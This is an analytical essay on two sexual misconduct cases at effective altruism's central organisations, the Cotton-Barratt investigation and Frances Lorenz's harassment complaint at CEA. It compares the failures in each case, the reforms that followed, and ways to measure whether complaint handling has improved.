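Outside lawyers have investigated two cases of sexual misconduct at effective altruism's central organisations. The first concerned a trustee of the charity that housed CEA, and the second a member of CEA's staff. In both cases, people with the authority to act knew enough to start asking questions long before they did, and the organisation acted more firmly once the matter was public or about to become public. CEA and its parent charity reformed their procedures between the two cases, but several failures recurred.

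Nobody has published either full report. The public has the boards' summary for the first case and, for the second, the complainant's account (which quotes a few sentences from the investigator) and the chief executive's reply.

### Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation

Effective Ventures consists of two charities, one British and one American, which legally housed CEA and several other projects. On 11 February 2023, eight days after TIME published Alter's *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (2023), Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned from the British charity's board. In *EV UK board statement on Owen's resignation*, the remaining trustees (Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that he was the unnamed man a job applicant had described in the article. The incident happened more than five years earlier, before he joined the board in 2020. His account differed from TIME's in scope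 and emphasis, but he acknowledged making significant mistakes and said he also regretted his behaviour in other cases.

The woman had told Julia Wise of CEA's Community Health team about this in 2021. Wise said in a reply to Zabel and colleagues that she had asked the woman what she wanted, then spoken to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues. Cotton-Barratt apologised, and the woman wrote that she felt relieved and appreciated the help. Wise also learned, partly from him, of a couple of other questionable interactions with women. A few months before the TIME report, he told her that he had recently made another woman uncomfortable. Wise later said it was a mistake not to have contacted that woman.

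Wise had two conflicts of interest. She was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's, and he sat on the board of the charity that employed her. She told the woman about the friendship, and they went ahead because neither could think of a better option. Wise told her manager part of the story and discussed it with a university colleague of Cotton-Barratt's who was then a trustee. The full boards heard about it only after TIME published its article. When a reader asked whether anyone would have investigated without the article, Wise said she hoped she would eventually have told the board, but might not have.

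### What the boards decided

The Effective Ventures boards commissioned an investigation led by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills and published their own conclusions in January 2024 in *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. They found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that several were upset by how often he did so and what he said. In at least one case, he kept trying to make contact after being asked to stop. Some of this happened after Wise had told him such conduct was inappropriate. The boards concluded that he had caused substantial harm, which he should at least partly have foreseen.

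Effective Ventures' boards banned him for two years from working for its projects or attending its events. Before returning, he would have to complete training on sexual misconduct, and he would need the boards' permission to attend overnight events. The ban was counted from his resignation, so almost half of it had passed when the boards announced it, although CEA had already told him to stay away from its events.

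Cotton-Barratt replied that the findings gave a broadly accurate first impression. He said he had handled romantic attraction badly and hurt people, and that it was fair to expect him to have known better. The finding about continued contact confused him. He said he would respect the restrictions and avoid anything to do with romance in the community for some time.

The boards also found that the Community Health team had made important mistakes, though not deliberately. The team had no clear rule about when to inform the boards, few people checked Wise's decisions, and nobody prioritized getting more information from at least one of the women. The boards had no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise, but thought the appearance of bias damaged the investigation's credibility. They considered suspending or dismissing staff but decided against it.

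Effective Ventures advised readers to draw weaker conclusions from the summary than they would from a fuller one, because it left out details that could identify the women. The summary doesn't say how many women there were. The investigators interviewed women whom Wise already knew about, so they could have missed anyone who had never complained. But Cotton-Barratt accepts most of the findings, so the main facts are not in dispute.

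### A document at CEA

The second complainant, Frances Lorenz, helped to organise CEA's conferences. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (February 2026), she says that a colleague she calls Riley wrote a long document in November 2024 and sent it to human resources (HR), the chief executive, his manager and two other colleagues. It described a rape that Lorenz had suffered outside work that summer, speculated about her mental health and recounted how Riley had twice asked her out. At least 11 people eventually had access to it, in an organisation of about 50.

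None of them officially told her. One recipient told her informally and read her parts of the document, but worried about getting into trouble for it. Lorenz then contacted the Community Health team. She understood that the team tried to step in but that CEA told it not to get involved in an HR matter. She heard nothing more, and in August 2025, nine months after Riley sent the document, she complained to CEA's legal team.

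Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, replied publicly on 3 March 2026. He apologised to Lorenz, said he was among those whose actions and inaction had harmed her, and agreed that CEA had not investigated until she approached the lawyers. He said that Riley had submitted the document to complain about a colleague's behaviour, and that staff had focused on evaluating that complaint and failed to see that what Riley had written about Lorenz also needed investigating. Lorenz answered that a document sent to five people was no longer a confidential complaint, and that she would never have known there was anything to report if one recipient hadn't gone against the leadership.

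Robinson's explanation plausibly accounts for how HR first classified the document, but it is less convincing for the following nine months, when each new reader could have noticed the problem.

### Two external findings

CEA hired outside counsel to decide whether the document was harassment, but CEA's own legal team did the interviews. In October 2025 the outside counsel concluded that the document was harassment. CEA ordered Lorenz and Riley not to contact each other, and promised to train managers and update its policies. Riley could still work in the same office and attend the conferences Lorenz organised. Lorenz, who recalls suggestions that she and Riley keep to separate walking routes and mealtimes, resigned.

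Lorenz then appealed to the board, which appointed another investigator. He found that Riley's conduct was sexual harassment under the UK's Equality Act 2010, and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The Act covers unwanted conduct that has the purpose or effect of violating a person's dignity or creating a hostile or degrading environment, so someone can commit harassment without intending to. To judge the effect, an investigator considers how the recipient saw the conduct, the circumstances, and whether the reaction was reasonable. The duty to take reasonable preventive steps comes from a later law, the Worker Protection Act 2023.

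An employment tribunal is unlikely to test these findings, because Lorenz accepted compensation in exchange for not bringing a claim. But CEA or its board chose both investigators, so bias in her favour is unlikely to explain two findings against the organisation's interests. According to Lorenz, the second investigator thought managers had failed to recognise the harassment, and he did not accuse them of knowingly allowing it.

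After the appeal, CEA started a process that led to Riley's resignation. Robinson sent Lorenz a written apology that used the words "sexual harassment", and she found it sincere. CEA also paid for a lawyer to advise her on the settlement and agreed to leave out a confidentiality clause.

Lorenz asked Robinson what had changed between the two decisions. The only changes she knew of, besides the second investigation, were that she had told the board she intended to write publicly and that a respected senior man in the community had contacted Robinson on her behalf. Robinson said legal limits prevented him from disclosing more. The second finding may have been enough to change CEA's response, but the other two explanations remain possible on the public evidence.

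Sarah Gokhale, the colleague who left CEA over the case, writes in Lorenz's October 2026 call for incident reports that she criticised its handling in her exit interview, but that nobody passed the criticism on to the leadership.

### The reforms

The Community Health team changed its procedures first. In May 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community Health & Special Projects* listed two contact people, an anonymous reporting form and typed conversations for people who didn't want to give their names. Chana Messinger, who oversaw the team's internal review, described further changes in the discussion of *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. The reviewers had consulted seven professionals in fields such as HR and law, as well as two effective altruists with relevant experience.

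| Date | Area | Change |
|---|---|---|
| By May 2023 | Reporting | Anonymous form and anonymous typed conversations |
| By January 2024 | Complaint handling | More than one caseworker sees most cases, and reminders prompt staff to follow up old ones |
| By January 2024 | Conflicts of interest | Caseworkers hand cases to colleagues more readily, and the boards consult the team before appointing trustees |
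| January 2024 | Oversight | The boards order written rules on conflicts of interest and on when to inform senior people |
| By October 2024 | Workplace policy | Effective Ventures' revised anti-harassment policy names more contacts and offers an anonymous form |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | Training | CEA promises training for all managers, then begins several kinds of training |
| By February 2026 | HR and relationships | CEA hires an experienced HR manager and adopts a policy on professional and personal interactions |

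The team was also building a system to alert it when different caseworkers received complaints about the same person. The system addresses a weakness in the first case, where incidents that seemed minor individually formed a pattern. For complaints about the team's own bosses, which were harder to handle, Messinger planned to ask someone outside Effective Ventures for an independent view, but acknowledged that a suitable person might not always be willing.

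*Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, 2023) describes a wider effort to identify useful reforms at other organisations. Wise worked with Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy. She interviewed about 20 people in six countries, including current and former leaders and specialists in whistleblowing. Each organisation would still have to adopt and enforce any reforms the project identified.

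Lorenz welcomed the new HR manager but thought the new relationship policy was ineffective. CEA's previous policy had already required managers to act on suspected harassment and made them subject to discipline if they didn't. Riley had sent a written account of the harassment to several of the people responsible for receiving reports. In her view, a clearer policy would not have made the problem any more obvious to them.

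Readers of her post also disagreed about what a relationship policy should forbid. One thought nobody in a small organisation should ask out a colleague. Others considered this acceptable if neither person managed the other and the person asking accepted a refusal. A compromise was to let people ask only once, since a colleague who later changes their mind already knows of the interest. That rule would have prohibited Riley's second approach without regulating relationships that both people wanted.

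### Which failures recurred

| Problem | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Senior people knew something but did not act | Wise's manager and a trustee knew part of the story | The chief executive, HR and other managers had received the document |
| Conflict of interest | Wise was a friend of the accused man, who sat on her employer's board | CEA's own lawyers did the first interviews, and CEA did not investigate the managers who had received the document |
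| One side was missing | Wise did not contact a woman he had told her about | Lorenz could not read the document before the first finding |
| Publicity came before stronger action | The boards commissioned lawyers after TIME's report | Riley left after Lorenz told the board that she would publish |

CEA was still legally part of Effective Ventures while the document circulated. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) lists CEA among the British charity's projects. Effective Ventures, whose boards had demanded better rules in 2024, was therefore still responsible for CEA when the second case began.

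The reforms made after the first case were poorly suited to the second. The boards had wanted rules about when to escalate a complaint to senior people, but in the second case the chief executive was one of the document's first readers. Most of the other changes applied to the Community Health team, whereas CEA treated the document as an HR matter. The second case therefore provides little evidence of how well the team now handles complaints from the wider community, but it does show that better casework by the team could not protect CEA's own staff if CEA excluded the team.

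The conflict of interest in the second case is harder to excuse because the boards had recently criticised the same kind of problem. Lorenz asked why CEA hadn't investigated the managers who did nothing. CEA told her that it had wanted to finish quickly for her benefit and that investigating itself would have caused delay. An outside investigator could have investigated the managers separately while CEA dealt with Riley.

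CEA brought in outside counsel soon after Lorenz's formal complaint and had a finding about two months later. This was faster than in the first case, when outside lawyers became involved only in 2023, although Wise had known since 2021. The reforms may not be the reason, however, since Lorenz says the director of her team pushed for the external review.

### What changed measurably

There is little public evidence that the reforms have made misconduct rarer or improved how the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) handles it. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that participation in its programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025, well above the target of 7.5–10%, but this growth doesn't show whether CEA protects participants. If the rate of complaints per participant stayed the same, a 25% rise in participation would increase 20 complaints a year to 25.

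Other available measures don't show that reforms have worked, either. In the EA Survey, the gap in satisfaction between men and everyone else was almost the same in 2024 as in 2022. AI safety has had more success with recruitment, at least at MATS, where women's share of applicants has grown. This doesn't show that any particular reform attracted them. Mentoring schemes for women are also hard to judge, because women who apply for a mentor may already be more likely to stay. A scheme with too few places could choose between suitable applicants by lottery, then compare the share of selected and unselected applicants still in the field two years later.

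Counting sexual complaints wouldn't work well even if CEA published the count every year. Suppose such complaints arrive independently, at an average of three a year, the number of clearly sexual cases on Wise's list. The chance of receiving no more than one in a given year is

e^−3 × (1 + 3) ≈ 20%.

CEA could therefore appear to have cut complaints by two thirds when nothing had changed. Even if the reforms halved the average number of complaints, CEA would still have a 19% chance of receiving three or more in a year. Better handling could also encourage more women to report.

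Bad publicity can discourage people from reporting incidents. A commenter on *CEA's response to sexual harassment* knew of similar or worse incidents elsewhere in effective altruism, AI safety and the rationalist community. They had planned to report them to CEA but decided not to after reading Lorenz's post. If others felt the same, CEA could receive fewer complaints in 2026 because people trust it less.

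Measures of how CEA handles complaints would be more informative, because every case provides some evidence. CEA could report how long staff took to contact the person affected and to reach a decision, and how often the decision-maker had a personal or professional tie to either side. In Lorenz's case, the investigation took nine months to start and about two more to reach its first finding. CEA could publish yearly averages across all its complaints without identifying anyone.

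### Outside investigators or informal resolution

Informal handling lets a complainant keep some control. The woman who went to Wise in 2021 got the steps she asked for and was relieved. A compulsory formal investigation might have discouraged her from coming forward. But an apology to her could not protect other women. One solution would be to let a complainant decide how to resolve her complaint, while somebody else checks whether the same man has upset other people.

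Lorenz is more sceptical of informal procedures. She argues that organisations in effective altruism encourage employees to think everyone is on the same team, and that this fails victims when the other side has more power. CEA's lawyers told her they had skipped a formal grievance hearing to spare her the burden of running the process, and that they had not applied the legal test for sexual harassment because she hadn't asked for it. An employee in that position loses the protection of a formal procedure but still has to know the law well enough to ask for the right test.

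She therefore advises women to get outside support. A commenter who knew American law agreed, pointing out that HR departments and company lawyers work for the employer and that the US deadline for a discrimination claim is often 180 days. Someone in the US who waited nine months before complaining, as Lorenz did, could lose the right to sue.

Hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee independence, because the organisation still pays them and decides what to ask them. CEA's first outside counsel relied on interviews by CEA's staff. The investigator in the appeal spoke to the people involved himself and reached a more serious conclusion, so who gathers the evidence may matter as much as who decides.

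Readers also disagreed about whether CEA needed more professional staff. Some blamed a habit of hiring people for talent and shared values over experience. One replied that they could see the document was unacceptable despite having no HR experience. Another suggested finding out how much the HR staff had worked outside effective altruism. If they had done so very little, experienced recruits might help, but if they had done so a fair amount, the cause probably lay elsewhere.

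After the first case, a reader proposed a simpler safeguard, in which one person removes the names from a complaint and another decides what should happen. The Community Health team said it had sometimes done this. Removing names would reduce favouritism towards friends, but in a small community the details of a serious case may still reveal who is involved.

### Protecting complainants and treating the accused fairly

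Some people thought Cotton-Barratt's ban was too long. Jonas Vollmer, who had worked with him, supported a temporary ban but called two years a long time, and hoped other organisations would consider inviting him back. In the discussion of *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*, Vollmer attributed the behaviour to a poor understanding of other people's emotions and of his own power, and thought Cotton-Barratt had learned from it. Another reader objected that male colleagues would have the same good impression of a man who charmed them and harassed women. A third replied that testimony from someone who knows the accused must count as some evidence.

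The last two readers were both partly right. Suppose someone thinks an accused man is equally likely to have reformed or to be good at charming colleagues. If a colleague would vouch for him 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, the colleague's endorsement raises the chance that he has reformed from 50% to 60%. That is evidence, but it is too weak to settle whether he should mentor students again. Women he has had influence over since then could provide stronger evidence.

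Public praise for an accused man also has drawbacks. One reader asked the people who had written such praise to consider how it would look to the women who had complained, and whether it would encourage others to speak up. But a community cannot correct an excessive penalty if nobody is allowed to argue against it.

Lorenz thinks people in effective altruism pay far too much attention to intent. An organisation that assumes its members mean well and relies on what they say about their motives will almost never find abuse. Under the Equality Act, conduct can be harassment because of its effect alone. Intent still matters when an organisation chooses a penalty, since a man who didn't understand the harm may be easier to teach than one who didn't care. It matters much less in deciding whether the person he harmed needs protection from him at work.

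One commenter with an autism diagnosis worried about attributing such behaviour to social difficulties. The commenter wrote that autistic people may make more innocent mistakes, but that this explanation also gives manipulative people an excuse and could make employers reluctant to hire autistic people.

Fairness was more complicated in the second case because Riley had made a complaint of his own. Robinson said CEA had a duty to evaluate it confidentially and not to retaliate. One commenter defended CEA, arguing that HR shouldn't alert the subject of a complaint or punish the person who made it. Others replied that nobody had established that Lorenz was the subject, and that making a complaint doesn't give an employee the right to describe a colleague's rape.

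Lorenz suggested a procedure that would have respected both employees' rights. HR could have told Riley to stop sharing the document and asked him to resubmit his complaint without other people's private information. It could then have investigated his complaint and his conduct towards Lorenz separately.

Temporary restrictions can also be fair to both sides if they burden the accused only slightly. Lorenz, whose job was to organise CEA's conferences, wanted CEA to keep Riley away from them for a time. His attendance was optional. CEA refused, even though its outside counsel had by then found that he had harassed her.
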